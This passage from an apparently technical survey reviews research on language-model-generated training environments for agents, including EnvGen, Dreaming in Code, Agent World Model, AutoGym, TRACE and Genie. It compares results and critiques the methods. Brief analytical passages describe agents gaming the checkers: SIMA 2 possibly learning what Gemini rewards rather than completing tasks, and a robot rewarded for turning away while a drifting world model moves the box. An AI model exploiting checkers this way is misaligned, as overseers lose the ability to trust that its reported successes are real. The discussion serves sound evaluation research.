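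The loop had four rounds, with one call to the model in each. A small agent trained in the modified games and then in the ordinary one, and the model received the agent's success rate on every achievement. If the agent was bad at collecting coal, the next settings could make coal easier to practise. After the four rounds, the agent trained for another million steps in the ordinary game. It scored 32.2%, compared with 26.4% for the same agent trained for the same total number of steps in the ordinary game alone. Keeping the first round's settings throughout gave 29.9%. Adaptation therefore accounts for 2.3 percentage points of the 5.8-point gain, and the rest came from using modified games. Two other curricula, one that went from easy to hard and one that always chose the hardest games, both scored 26.8%.

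The size of this gain depends on the measure. Crafter's score is

S = exp( (1/22) Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1,

where sᵢ is the success rate on achievement i in percent. Because of the logarithm, raising a rare achievement from 1% to 10% counts about 16 times as much as raising a common one from 80% to 89%. The average reward hardly distinguishes the methods: 12.6 with EnvGen, 12.6 with fixed settings and 12.1 with the ordinary game, with reported spreads of 0.6 or more. The benefit was concentrated in difficult achievements such as iron tools.

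In *Dreaming in Code*, the open-weight model Qwen3-235B writes levels as programs rather than settings. The game is Craftax, which is larger than Crafter and has several dungeon floors below the surface. Each program sets the world's rules and contents, the player's starting items, and a goal made up of the game's achievements. The aim is a single agent that does well in the ordinary game, so a fifth of all training takes place there.

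Mitsides and colleagues' system begins each round by choosing a parent level for the model to modify. A level qualifies if the agent solves it at least 50% of the time but solves each level derived from it less than 25% of the time. The system picks among the qualifying levels with probability proportional to learnability, so a level with a 50% solve rate is almost three times as likely to be chosen as one with a 90% solve rate.

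The model receives the parent level's description and the agent's success rates on that level and on the achievements of the ordinary game. It first writes a description of the new level and then the code. About 60% of programs compile and get through a short trial without failing. OMNI-EPIC repairs broken code, but Mitsides and colleagues found that repairs were not worthwhile. Instead, they request 12 programs for every 10 places and fill any gaps with old levels. The system also regularly brings back old levels for practice, favouring those with high learnability and those it has not used for a long time.

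In one lineage, a level for making iron armour began with workstations already built and extra resources nearby. Once the agent became good at it, the model wrote a successor without this help and with more goals. Later levels added more enemies and finally sent the player down to the second dungeon floor. The average solve rate across the levels in use stayed close to 50% throughout training. Mitsides and colleagues have published complete archives of five runs online, including the model's reasoning, the code and the agent's results for every level.

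The comparison used 1,024 newly generated worlds, with agents trained for two billion steps and eight random seeds per method. The return adds up points for achievements, from 1 for collecting wood to 8 for defeating the necromancer. Agents trained with Dreaming in Code had an average return of 48.55, about 17% higher than the strongest rival's 41.59. The gap was wider on some skills. They made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best rival, and reached the second dungeon floor in 32%, compared with 9%. They defeated the gnome warriors who live there in 15% of episodes, while agents trained by the other methods never did.

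The researchers then removed or weakened one part at a time, with five seeds for each variant:

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Qwen model with 80 billion parameters instead of 235 billion | 45.88 |
| Qwen model with 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Model sets goals but cannot change the world or rules | 42.82 |
| No curriculum, ordinary game only (eight seeds) | 41.59 |
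| Model receives neither a parent level nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

Machine-written levels were no more useful than the ordinary game when the model was given neither a parent level nor the agent's results. This is stronger evidence for the closed loop than Eurekaverse's No Feedback version offers, because the model still wrote full levels and could make them as easy as it liked. It does not show which of the two missing inputs mattered more. Choosing parents at random instead of by learnability made little difference early in the game and lowered the average by only two points, but late in the game, success against gnome warriors fell from 14.7% to 0.6%.

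If the outcome of a level depends on chance, its learnability can stay high, as with a random checker, and the system will keep selecting it. Mitsides and colleagues expect this to be less of a problem in Craftax, where success depends mostly on skill. They suggest also measuring how fast the solve rate changes, since it would not improve on a level decided purely by chance.

### What the comparisons isolate

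Some parts of a training loop could help an agent regardless of what wrote the levels. Zala and colleagues tested the language model's own contribution most directly, by replacing the names of EnvGen's settings with obscure ones. The model could still change every value and still received the agent's results, but it could no longer use what it knew about how coal or skeletons matter in such a game. The agent's score fell from 32.2% to 28.5%, so about two thirds of the gain over ordinary training depended on prior knowledge that the original names let the model use.

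Changing the language model also changed the results. With fixed settings, EnvGen's agent scored 29.9% when GPT-4-Turbo wrote them and 21.5% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did, which was worse than with no generated games. In Dreaming in Code, replacing the largest Qwen model with the smallest, while keeping the same prompts and interface, erased 4.2 of the 7.0 points gained. Some of that loss could arise if the weaker model writes more programs that fail to compile, leaving fewer new levels in each batch.

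None of these studies includes a simple program that could adapt the environment to the learner in the same ways as the language model. Eurekaverse's random courses never adapted to the robot. In Dreaming in Code, the rival curricula could only choose between random seeds for the map, and could not give the player an iron sword or weaken a gnome. None of them beat training on the ordinary game without a curriculum, so the 17% is in effect a gain over standard training. The variant that could only set goals shows that most of this gain came from control over the world and the rules. A program that randomly changed starting items and enemy strength, and kept the levels with high learnability, would have the same control without any knowledge of the game. POET improved its courses in a similar way.

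The comparison with human designers raises a different problem. Liang and colleagues point out that they did not count the time people spent perfecting the human-designed courses, while Eurekaverse had to design its courses and train on them within the same number of steps. This favours the human designers. But people also wrote Eurekaverse's prompt, which specifies obstacle widths, forbids tunnels, suggests dog parks and playgrounds as inspiration and includes worked examples. The prompt for Dreaming in Code contains the rules of Craftax and pages of advice on designing a curriculum, and the researchers wrote four starting levels by hand. Both systems shift human expertise from designing levels to writing instructions, and nobody measured how much effort the instructions took.

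A curriculum component can also seem useful only because another part of the system is poorly tuned. An earlier version of Eurekaverse brought back old courses on which the robot had been making progress, and this improved the results. Liang and colleagues later adjusted the rule that moves the robot between a course's ten difficulty levels. The advantage then disappeared, and they removed that component. Other components could also lose their advantage if researchers tuned the simpler methods equally hard.

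Methods trained for the same number of steps can still use different amounts of computation. Eurekaverse trained eight policies in each round and kept the best, whereas Liang and colleagues describe Initial Envs as one policy trained for the same number of steps. Choosing the best of eight can raise a score even if all the courses are equally good. Dreaming in Code took about 32 hours on hardware where training in the ordinary game took 9, and its language model ran on four more processors. Nearly half of the 32 hours went into recompiling the training program for new levels. In 32 hours, an agent in the ordinary game could have taken more than three times as many steps. Extra steps help, at least in Crafter, where the score from training in the ordinary game alone rose from 21.1% after 1.24 million steps to 26.4% after 1.96 million. It is unknown whether extra steps would have closed the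 gap in Craftax, and success rates of zero against the gnomes suggest that they might not for some skills.

The number of runs also limits how reliable the averages are. Eurekaverse bases its rankings on three seeds and on test courses that its own designers put together. EnvGen has 30 runs for each result, but they come from three sets of generated games with ten seeds each, so its ranking of GPT-4-Turbo above GPT-3.5-Turbo compares three samples of each model's work.

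## Scaling experiments with machine-written software environments

The agents in the previous comparisons each trained for one game or one kind of terrain. Agents that use office and web software have to work across many different applications. An agent that handles refunds may next have to book a clinic appointment with tools it has never used. Researchers therefore have language models write hundreds or thousands of separate applications in which other language models can train. By varying the number of applications, they can test whether training on more of them keeps improving a model's performance on unfamiliar software.

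### A refund request as an environment

Such an environment usually has a database, a set of tools that read and change it, and tasks with checkers. Suppose the generator starts from the words "online kitchenware shop". It designs tables for customers, orders and refunds and fills them with invented records, including order 1042, a £38 kettle paid for by card. Then it writes tools such as `find_orders`, `get_order` and `create_refund`. The agent can reach the database only through these tools. Its task is a message from a customer: "The kettle in order 1042 arrived broken. Please refund it to my card."

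The checker compares the database before and after the attempt:

```
success(before, after):
    new = rows in after.refunds that are not in before.refunds
    return new contains exactly one row
       and that row is (order 1042, £38, card)
       and after.orders[1042].status == "refunded"
       and no other order has changed
```

The agent may look up the order in any way, since only the result counts. If it writes a confirmation but never calls `create_refund`, it fails. Without the last condition, an agent that also cancelled a stranger's order would pass, which is a false positive. A stricter condition, that nothing else in the database may change, would cause false negatives if the shop's tools log every call in the database. This kind of checker is poorly suited to requests that the agent should refuse, because the correct final state is an unchanged database, which an agent that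 does nothing also produces.

### Where the data, tools and checks come from

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, used GPT-5 to write 1,000 database-backed environments with ten tasks each. The only human input was a list of 100 popular website names. The model used these to propose new applications, and filters dropped near-duplicates and sites that mainly display content, such as news. The model wrote the tasks first, to serve as requirements, and then the database, sample records and tools needed to carry them out. Environments average 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. As in OMNI-EPIC, the model had up to five attempts to fix code that crashed. The process cost about $57 per 100 environments.

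Wang and colleagues use code to compare the database before and after each attempt, and GPT-5 then reads the findings and the record of the attempt and gives the verdict. They describe cases in which one part alone would have failed. In one, the database looked the same before and after a successful attempt, so the code would have rejected it. In another, a misleading error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the duplicate. Every later tool call succeeded, and only the database comparison revealed that the intended event had not changed.

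The similarly named *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) drew more on real material. It took its themes from public specifications of real tool servers, tool documentation and industrial product requirements. For each theme, one agent searched the web for real data to fill a database, and another wrote tools and tests for them. The pipeline kept a tool if it passed more than half of its tests, so some faulty tools could remain. It produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

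Agent-World creates many of its tasks by generating the solution first. A program picks a chain of tools in which one tool's output can serve as the next one's input, such as creating an order and then looking up its details. It runs the chain, and a language model writes a request that the result answers. For tasks that need loops or conditions, the model writes a Python solution and a checking script. An agent then attempts each task five times, and the task stays only if at least two attempts succeed or agree on an answer. Agent World Model has no such feasibility test.

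*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) fixes the solution even earlier. Its generator writes a blueprint with the solution path, the required data, the distractions and the success criteria before it builds the environment. In the main example, a purchasing manager asks whether his Asia-Pacific suppliers are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". The blueprint specifies that the agent must filter a delivery log, compute the share of on-time deliveries and compare it with the right threshold in a policy table. The generator adds a misleading 85% threshold for a different measure and a log that shows only 50 rows at a time, although 96 are relevant. It then runs the solution on the finished database to obtain the expected answer, which is that 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) were on time, below the required 90%. Running the solution guards against an answer that the model wrote into the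 blueprint without computing it.

An existing website can serve as a template for a generated environment. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, gave a coding agent screenshots of real sites and had it write working imitations, each with its own database. The coding agent clicked through each copy in a browser and fixed the faults it found. Each site and its tasks took an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60 to produce. Because the researchers control the copies, agents in training can practise without spamming a real service, and a short program can read the correct answer from the database. For example, in an imitation of an apartment-rental site, the program sorts the listings for Columbus, Ohio, by price and returns the name and rent of the first.

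*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a layer of machine-written code around an existing environment instead of writing a new one, and keeps the original checker. For example, if the task is to put a clean mug on a desk in a simulated house, the layer can hide the mug in a closed drawer before the agent starts, shorten the descriptions of the room, or block an action until the agent has met some condition. It can also join two tasks into one long episode. A language model examines the agent's attempts, writes changes aimed at its weaknesses, and uses new attempts to test whether the altered task is still solvable. Keeping the original checker removes the risk of a faulty new one, but human-written checkers have faults too. Wang and colleagues point out that the checkers of three well-known benchmarks, WebArena, τ²-bench and SWE-bench, needed later corrections.

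Software repair offers ready-made material for both environments and checkers. The agent starts with a code repository that contains a fault, edits files and runs commands, and the checker is a set of tests that the repaired code must pass. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes SWE-smith as scaling up this kind of training by building new tasks, and the environments to run them, from existing codebases.

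### Performance against the number of environments

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 526 of their environments to train three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tested the models on three benchmarks. BFCL measures whether a model calls functions correctly; τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company; and MCP-Universe uses real tool servers. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCL, from 26.4% to 33.5% on τ²-bench and from 6.7% to 11.2% on MCP-Universe.

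The scaling experiment compared versions of the smallest model trained on 10, 100 and 526 environments. With 10 environments, performance fell sharply, probably because the model overfitted to the few applications it saw. Performance was much better with 100 and better still with 526.

Dong and colleagues later tested the trained Agent World Model agents themselves. On τ²-bench they found almost the same gain for the 8-billion model, from 26.2% to 34.4%. On a newer version of BFCL they found none, with an overall score of 40.4% before training and 40.0% after. The difference is clearest in two categories that consist of single-turn requests:

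| BFCL category and tester | Qwen3-8B untrained | Trained on Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-live, Wang and colleagues | 59.6% | 80.4% |
| Non-live, Dong and colleagues | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Live, Wang and colleagues | 58.0% | 72.4% |
| Live, Dong and colleagues | 80.9% | 80.5% |

The likely reason is that Wang and colleagues required every model to find and call functions through two general tools, `list_tools` and `call_tool`. Their own agents had trained with these tools and lost reward for using them wrongly, while the untrained model had never practised with them. Much of the gain on BFCL may reflect this familiarity with the interface. Consistent with this, the gain was 26.7 points on BFCL tasks that need few calls and only 1.1 points on those that need many. The improvement on τ²-bench is more convincing because a second group reproduced it with a competing system.

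Agent-World reports the longest scaling curve. Dong and colleagues trained on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and averaged the scores on four parts of their benchmarks. The average rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the largest jumps between 10 and 500 environments and smaller gains after that. About half of the increase came from web search, which rose from 7% to 47%.

This curve doesn't isolate the effect of the environments either. Before reinforcement learning, the main Agent-World models were trained to imitate 40,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model, Doubao-Seed-1.8. The zero-environment scores match those of the original Qwen3-8B, which had no such training, so some of the rise may come from the imitation training. The gains between 100 and 1,978 environments are better evidence of the environments' effect, if all those runs began with the same imitation training.

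Dong and colleagues' headline score on τ²-bench also needs correcting. They report 61.8% for their 8-billion-parameter model, but the scores they list for the benchmark's three parts, 72.8%, 50.9% and 40.0%, average 54.6%. The averages they report for the untrained model and the rival systems match the listed parts. The corrected gain over the untrained model's 26.2% is still the largest of any system they trained or tested at this size.

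For recreated websites, Chae and colleagues used a simpler training method, in which agents attempted the generated tasks and the models learned to imitate the attempts that the checkers accepted. After training on 97 sites, Qwen3-4B improved from 7.9% to 13.9% on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on five self-hosted websites, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 3.0% to 12.7%. On Mind2Web-Online, which uses real websites, they gained 7 and 13 points respectively. Performance on both benchmarks generally rose with the number of sites. More sites would normally also produce more accepted attempts to train on, so part of the improvement may come from the larger amount of training data.

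### Number, variety and difficulty

Adding environments usually adds tasks, which changes how often the agent repeats each one. Wang and colleagues trained for up to 96 steps with 64 tasks per step, or at most 6,144 attempts at tasks. Ten of their environments together hold at most 100 tasks. If the smallest run lasted as long as the others, its agent saw each task more than 60 times on average, while the agent in the largest run saw each of its 3,315 tasks about twice. The poor result with 10 environments could therefore come from having too few environments or too few tasks.

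A cleaner experiment would keep the number of tasks and the amount of training fixed while varying the number of applications. For example, 1,000 tasks could come from 10 shops with 100 tasks each or from 100 shops with 10 each. To separate variety from number, researchers could compare 100 kinds of shop with 100 unrelated applications. None of these studies reports such a comparison. In their survey, Li and colleagues list scaling laws for environments and the relation between environments and particular abilities as future work.

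Huang and colleagues did hold the number of environments constant while changing how well they suited the learner. They gave a Gemini 3.5 Flash agent up to 300 software-repair environments from one of three sources: original benchmark tasks, tasks generated by SWE-smith, or original tasks altered to target the agent's current weaknesses. The agent's weights did not change. Instead, a model turned each batch of 50 environments into two or three written pieces of advice, called skills, which the agent could consult later. One such skill is to run the failing test before and after changing the code. These are the success rates on other tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench:

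| Source of the 300 environments | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (no skills) | 47.7% |
| SWE-smith | 50.4% |
| Original tasks | 52.1% |
| Original tasks altered for the agent (EnvHarness) | 54.8% |

The first two sources levelled off, while EnvHarness was still improving at 300 environments. Only EnvHarness chose each new batch based on the skills the agent already had, so this is the best evidence here that matching environments to the agent can matter more than adding more of them. The evidence is limited, though. In an earlier comparison of the same kind, results varied by 2 to 3 points between three runs, about as much as the gap between the top two rows. EnvHarness also uses extra attempts to diagnose the agent and test each alteration, and a count of environments doesn't include these attempts.

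Huang and colleagues found uneven benefits when they trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. In simulated household tasks, the altered environments raised success from 81.4% to 87.9% on familiar types of task but lowered it from 89.6% to 88.8% on unfamiliar ones. In a simulated web shop, they raised success from 66.0% to 67.4%.

A system that targets one benchmark can work with very few environments. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) had a model compare an agent's successes and failures on a benchmark and identify abilities missing from the failures. An ability was selected if it was missing in at least 10% of failures and its absence was at least 20 percentage points more common in failures than in successes. For each selected ability, a model wrote a small environment that could generate endless variations of a task requiring it. Training on two to four of these environments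 raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters from 32.9% to 48.2% on τ²-bench and from 26% to 41% on SWE-bench Verified. Training directly on the target environment with over four times as many attempts gave a τ²-bench score 10.4 points lower than TRACE's.

Agent-World also has a targeted stage, in which a model examines the agent's failures and writes new tasks for the environments where the agent does worst. Two rounds raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on BFCL from 52.4% to 55.8%, and raised the score of a model from a rival system, EnvScaler, from 47.6% to 50.0%. Dong and colleagues did not compare this with equally long training on untargeted tasks, so the improvement could come from the additional training.

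AutoGym shows that a generator can adjust difficulty without changing the application. Noronha and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 eight attempts at each task and called a task hard if the model succeeded in less than 30% of them and easy if it succeeded in at least 80%. Agent World Model's pipeline wrote tasks for the same tools, of which 90% were easy and 4% were hard. With AutoGym's more demanding settings, 39% of the tasks were hard, compared with 21.5% in a set written by human experts.

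However, these harder settings produced fewer tasks of intermediate difficulty, where learnability is highest. Only 10% of tasks were in that range, compared with 35% under AutoGym's easier settings. There is little evidence about training. Noronha and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model for 500 steps on a separate set of instruction-following tasks and describe the result as a clear learning signal.

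### Independence of the held-out tests

A gain on a benchmark shows general ability only if the benchmark did not shape the training tasks. Agent World Model nearly meets this standard, since its pipeline started from website names and took no tasks from the three benchmarks used to test it. Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler had an advantage over Agent World Model on τ²-bench because EnvScaler builds its environments from existing task sets, which may overlap with that benchmark.

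Chae and colleagues chose their websites from the lists behind Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Online but excluded any site that appeared in the tests. Their Mind2Web-Online result therefore measures transfer to new sites similar to the training sites, while WebArena-Lite tests transfer to less similar ones. Agent-World takes its training themes from public tool servers, and one of its benchmarks, MCP-Mark, tests agents on services such as GitHub and Notion. The same services could therefore appear in training and testing, even if the tasks differ.

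EnvHarness and TRACE have a narrower aim. For EnvHarness, Huang and colleagues split each benchmark into training and test tasks, so the test tasks are new but the software is familiar. In TRACE, the generator reads failed attempts from the target environment and copies its tools and rules. TRACE's large gains show that it can prepare an agent for that environment, as Kang and colleagues intended, but give little evidence of how the agent would handle different software.

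### Faulty tasks behind a rising curve

A scaling curve averages over all the training tasks, so it can rise even if many of them are broken. When two language models inspected 100 Agent World Model environments, one found at least one bug in 74% of them and the other in 83%. They judged that bugs blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks, respectively. Noronha and colleagues used the same pipeline to write 300 tasks for their comparison and kept only 217 after people reviewed the checkers and environments.

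The training method helps hide such faults. If a bug makes every attempt at a task fail with the same reward, the task wastes computing time and the model learns nothing from it. The curve may climb a little more slowly, but its shape doesn't show which tasks were impossible. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, 24% to 28% of the tasks were never solved. They present this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but some may have been impossible because of bugs.

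Faults can make tasks look harder than they are, as AutoGym's repairs show. Of 350 tasks written with the demanding settings, 57% at first looked hard for Claude Opus 4.6. The pipeline repaired faulty tasks in three rounds and discarded 70 that it could not fix. Of the remaining 280, 39% were hard. The number of easy tasks rose from 105 to about 143 even though the set had shrunk, so some tasks that the model had failed were easy once they worked.

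Errors in checkers are harder to notice, because a task with a bad checker can still produce a mixture of passes and failures. Four graduate students examined tasks for the recreated websites and judged that 90% were possible, but that only 76% of the checkers gave the right result. The most common fault occurred when a reset filled the database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched the site. Chae and colleagues say that rerunning the program that computes the answer can detect and fix this.

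The choice of checker can affect performance as much as adding hundreds of environments. Wang and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model with three different checkers. The untrained model scored 54.9 on BFCL. Training raised the score to 64.5 when the checker combined code and GPT-5 and to 55.7 when it used code alone, but lowered it to 51.9 when it used GPT-5 alone.

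## Models that act as the environment, from Genie to language-model simulators

In the environments described so far, code computes what happens next. In a world model, a trained network predicts it from the recent observations and the agent's action, so the `step` function is short:

```
step(action):
    frame = model(history, action)
    add action and frame to history
    return frame
```

The box environment's `step` also returned a reward and two signals that could end the episode. The model here returns none of these because it predicts only pictures. Google's *Ask a Techspert* describes a ball on the floor of such a world that rolls when the player bumps into it, with "no game engine running in the background".

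### How Genie learned controls from video

To learn the effects of actions, a world model needs information about which action led to which frame, but gameplay videos rarely record which buttons the players pressed. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) avoided the need for these records. They trained a three-part system with 11 billion parameters on about 30,000 hours of internet video of two-dimensional platform games, without any action labels.

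The video tokenizer compresses each frame into a grid of tokens, each with 1,024 possible values, and can turn tokens back into a picture. The rest of the system therefore has far less to predict than if it worked with individual pixels.

The latent action model infers the missing actions. During training, an encoder receives the earlier frames and the next frame, and outputs one of eight codes. A decoder receives the earlier frames and this code, and must reconstruct the next frame. Each code carries only three bits of information, so the encoder does best by using it for what the decoder can't predict from the earlier frames. In a platform game, that is mostly what the player did, such as walking left or jumping. The codes have no labels, so a user learns what each one does by trying it, but its meaning stays much the same from scene to scene.

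The dynamics model, which holds most of the parameters, predicts the tokens of the next frame from the tokens of the earlier frames and the action codes. To play, a user supplies a starting image and picks an action code. The dynamics model predicts the next frame's tokens, the tokenizer decodes them into an image, and the user picks another code.

Bruce and colleagues also tested whether the inferred actions could help train an agent. They used the latent action model to label videos of expert play in the game CoinRun, then trained a policy to predict those labels. With 200 examples for translating the labels into real button presses, this policy matched one trained on the true actions. The result suggests that the inferred actions are useful for training agents, but the policy was not trained inside a world that Genie had generated.

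### Genie 2, 3 and 4

Later versions moved to three dimensions and became fast enough for real-time play:

| Version | Picture | Length of play | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (early 2024) | 160 × 90 pixels, about 1 frame a second | Memory of 16 frames | Controls learned from unlabelled video |
| Genie 2 (December 2024) | 360p, slower than real time | Mostly 10 to 20 seconds | Three-dimensional worlds |
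| Genie 3 (August 2025) | 720p, 24 frames a second | A few minutes | Real-time play, text commands that change the world |
| Genie 4 (October 2026) | 720p, 24 frames a second | About a minute | Sound, Gemini models that plan events |

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* why it is hard to keep a generated world consistent. The model builds no three-dimensional map of the scene, so if a player returns to a place after a minute, it has to retrieve what was there from its record of the session. It must do this kind of lookup several times a second, and small inaccuracies tend to accumulate. Genie 3's worlds still stayed largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute.

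Genie 4 is the newest version of Genie as of December 2026. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced it in *Genie 4* on 27 October, and developers gained access on 19 November, according to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026). It combines a video generator with Google's Gemini language models. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), describes Gemini 3.8 Flash as planning events while the simulation runs. For example, if a stove catches fire, smoke should follow and then the sprinklers should start.

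Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists limits that matter for training. Details and objects can drift, especially in longer runs, after several complex prompts or as the user moves around. Interactions among several independent agents remain difficult. Text is often legible only if it appears in the prompt, which makes Genie 4 a poor substitute for office software. The same page gives "around a minute" of continuous interaction, while 虎嗅网 cites The Verge for up to two minutes of coherent scenes. Both are shorter than the few minutes DeepMind gave for Genie 3. The box task's 500 steps of 0.1 seconds would just fit into a minute.

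### Agents in Genie worlds

When it introduced Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) suggested that agents could train in "a limitless curriculum of novel worlds". The published evidence for this is still limited.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested SIMA, DeepMind's agent for following instructions in three-dimensional games, in worlds generated by Genie 3. The researchers set goals, and SIMA pursued them by sending navigation actions. They published recordings but no success rates. Because SIMA had learned its skills elsewhere, the test shows that an existing agent can operate in such worlds but does not show whether an agent can learn there.

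In November 2025, DeepMind announced SIMA 2, an agent built on Gemini. A Gemini model proposed tasks and estimated a reward for each attempt, and later versions of the agent trained on the resulting experience. DeepMind reported that the agent improved on tasks it had previously failed, without further human demonstrations, and that the process also worked in new Genie worlds. The announcement gave no success rates for those worlds and no comparison with equally long training in ordinary games. Because Gemini models proposed, attempted and scored the tasks, the agent may partly have learned to do what Gemini rewards rather than to complete the tasks. Testing it in an unfamiliar game, with code that checks whether it succeeded, would help to settle this.

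A year later, Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page still lists worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills as a future application. In an early robotics example on the page, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it renders the scene. The video illustrates the plan but is a weak test of whether it would work, because a caption stating that the gripper lifts a cup instructs the model to show a lifted cup, whether or not a real gripper could hold it. Another sample prompt asks for a robot arm that dispenses liquid into a lab plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks", and a world model that follows prompts well will show the sparks even if the real liquid would not produce them.

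### Judging success from pictures

Parker-Holder and Fruchter point out that Genie 3, like any environment, has no information about the agent's goal. But a Genie world also lacks the variables that a coded checker like `success` reads, so the judge has to be a person who watches the frames, a classifier trained to recognise success, or a vision-language model that answers a question such as "Is the box on the plate?" The same judge must also decide when an episode should end. Model-based judges can accept failed attempts, and drift in the generated world can cause further errors.

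Suppose the robot leaves the box beside the plate, turns away and turns back. If the world model now draws the box on the plate, the last frame shows a success, and even a judge that reads images perfectly will accept it. Training then rewards the robot for turning away. It is difficult to tell from the video alone whether the robot or the world model moved the box.

One way to avoid this is to keep the state in a simulator and use the video model only for appearance. DemoFoundry's pipeline does this when it turns successful simulated runs into realistic video. The simulator still determines what happened, and the positions in it are known.

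### Language models that answer every turn

For agents that work through text, a language model can act as the environment. If an agent handling a shop's orders calls `get_order(1042)`, the simulator model writes what the shop's software would plausibly return, so nobody has to build a database or tools. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these "text world models" and distinguishes between using the language model itself to compute each transition and having it write a program that does so.

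Researchers can prompt an existing model to act as the environment or fine-tune one on recorded interactions. One project in the survey, Word2World, collected 40,000 to 70,000 attempts in each of five text environments. Its models predicted single steps with about 99% accuracy in structured environments such as ALFWorld, a simulated household. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 30-step episode would have a 74% chance of containing no errors, and a 100-step episode would have a 37% chance.

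Web pages are harder to predict, since a page can contain thousands of tokens while a click changes only a few elements. Some simulators therefore predict only the change. In an experiment reported by Li and colleagues, written descriptions of changes were about as useful as full pages for choosing the next action when the agent planned only a few steps ahead, but they lost accuracy fastest as it planned further.

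The simulator relies on the transcript to stay consistent over a long episode. It may confirm a `create_refund` call and then, ten calls later, list the order as unrefunded, because no database forces the two replies to agree. Without a database, a checker also cannot compare the state before and after the attempt, so a model has to read the transcript and judge whether the agent completed the task.

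These simulators need very little data to start with. In Simia, another system in the survey, a language model simulates the user, the agent and the environment. It produced over 90,000 artificial transitions from a handful of recorded examples. The drawback is that no real software corrects the model's mistakes about how software behaves.

There is some evidence that agents can learn from a language model that acts as the environment. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, trained agents by reinforcement learning against a model that reasoned about each next state and supplied the reward. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning is possible but costly, their agents matched agents trained on real interactions, although the simulator itself drew on recordings from real environments.

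### Code world models

A code world model is a program that reproduces how an existing environment behaves. A language model writes the program before the agent starts, and the agent then uses it. Despite its name, the 2025 language model called Code World Model belongs to the previous kind, because it predicts the output of programs itself.

Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, tested the idea on 18 environments adapted from the Gymnasium library, including physics simulations of walking robots. For each one, the language model received a written description and, in most cases, ten recorded attempts, five of them with random actions and five somewhat better. It had to write a `step` function that returns the next state s′, the reward r and a signal d for the end of the episode. The recordings served as tests. The accuracy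 of a program over N recorded transitions is

A = (1/N) Σᵢ ( ⅓[ŝ′ᵢ = s′ᵢ] + ⅓[r̂ᵢ = rᵢ] + ⅓[d̂ᵢ = dᵢ] ),

where a hat marks the program's prediction and each bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Their method for finding a good program, GIF-MCTS, uses Monte Carlo tree search. This kind of search grows a tree of options and spends most of its effort on branches that have scored well, while still trying neglected ones. Here each node in the tree holds a program, and the language model can extend the tree in three ways:

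- *Generate*: keep the first lines of a program and write a new continuation.
- *Improve*: look at one transition that the program predicted wrongly, explain the error and revise the code.
- *Fix*: read the error message from a program that crashed and repair it.

A program that crashes would normally score 0, and the search would abandon it even if its logic was nearly right. GIF-MCTS therefore gives it a temporary score while it tries up to three times to repair the program.

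A planner then used the best program to try out actions in advance before acting in the real environment. Dainese and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 equals random play and 1 equals the same planner with the true environment as its model:

| Environments and language model | Accuracy | Scaled return |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete actions, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Discrete actions, Llama 3 70B | 0.84 | 0.76 |
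| Continuous actions, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Continuous actions, Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Returns are lower than accuracies mainly because programs often mispredict the end of an episode, which is rare in the recordings but may provide the entire reward. If 5 of 1,000 recorded steps end in success and only those steps earn a reward, a program that never ends an episode and never gives a reward predicts both signals with 99.5% accuracy, but leaves the planner with no reward to pursue. Measured accuracy also tends to be too high because it is calculated on the same recordings that guided the search.

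A further experiment used a simplified version of Read to Fight Monsters, a grid game in which the player must match items to monsters. This version had never been published, so the language model could not have memorised its code. With 10 calls to GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS wrote a program with 71% accuracy and a scaled return of 0.31. With 50 calls, accuracy reached 100% and the return reached 1.00. A rival method, WorldCoder, used 50 calls to write a program that was 64% accurate but almost useless for playing the game, with a return of −0.06, about the level of random play.

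These experiments tested planning and did not train a policy inside the programs. The models date from 2024, and by late 2026 Aggarwal and Welleck were using coding agents to build simulations of welding and titration. The need for recordings is a more lasting limitation because it restricts the method to environments that already exist, though recordings also help by exposing wrong rules. The method assumes that the environment is deterministic and fully visible. If a monster moves at random, even a correct program will often disagree with the recording.

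### Errors, inspection and cost

| | Ordinary code | Code world model | Language model, turn by turn | Video world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the state is | Variables | Variables | Transcript | Past frames |
| What people can inspect | Rules and state | Rules and state, against recordings | Replies | Frames |
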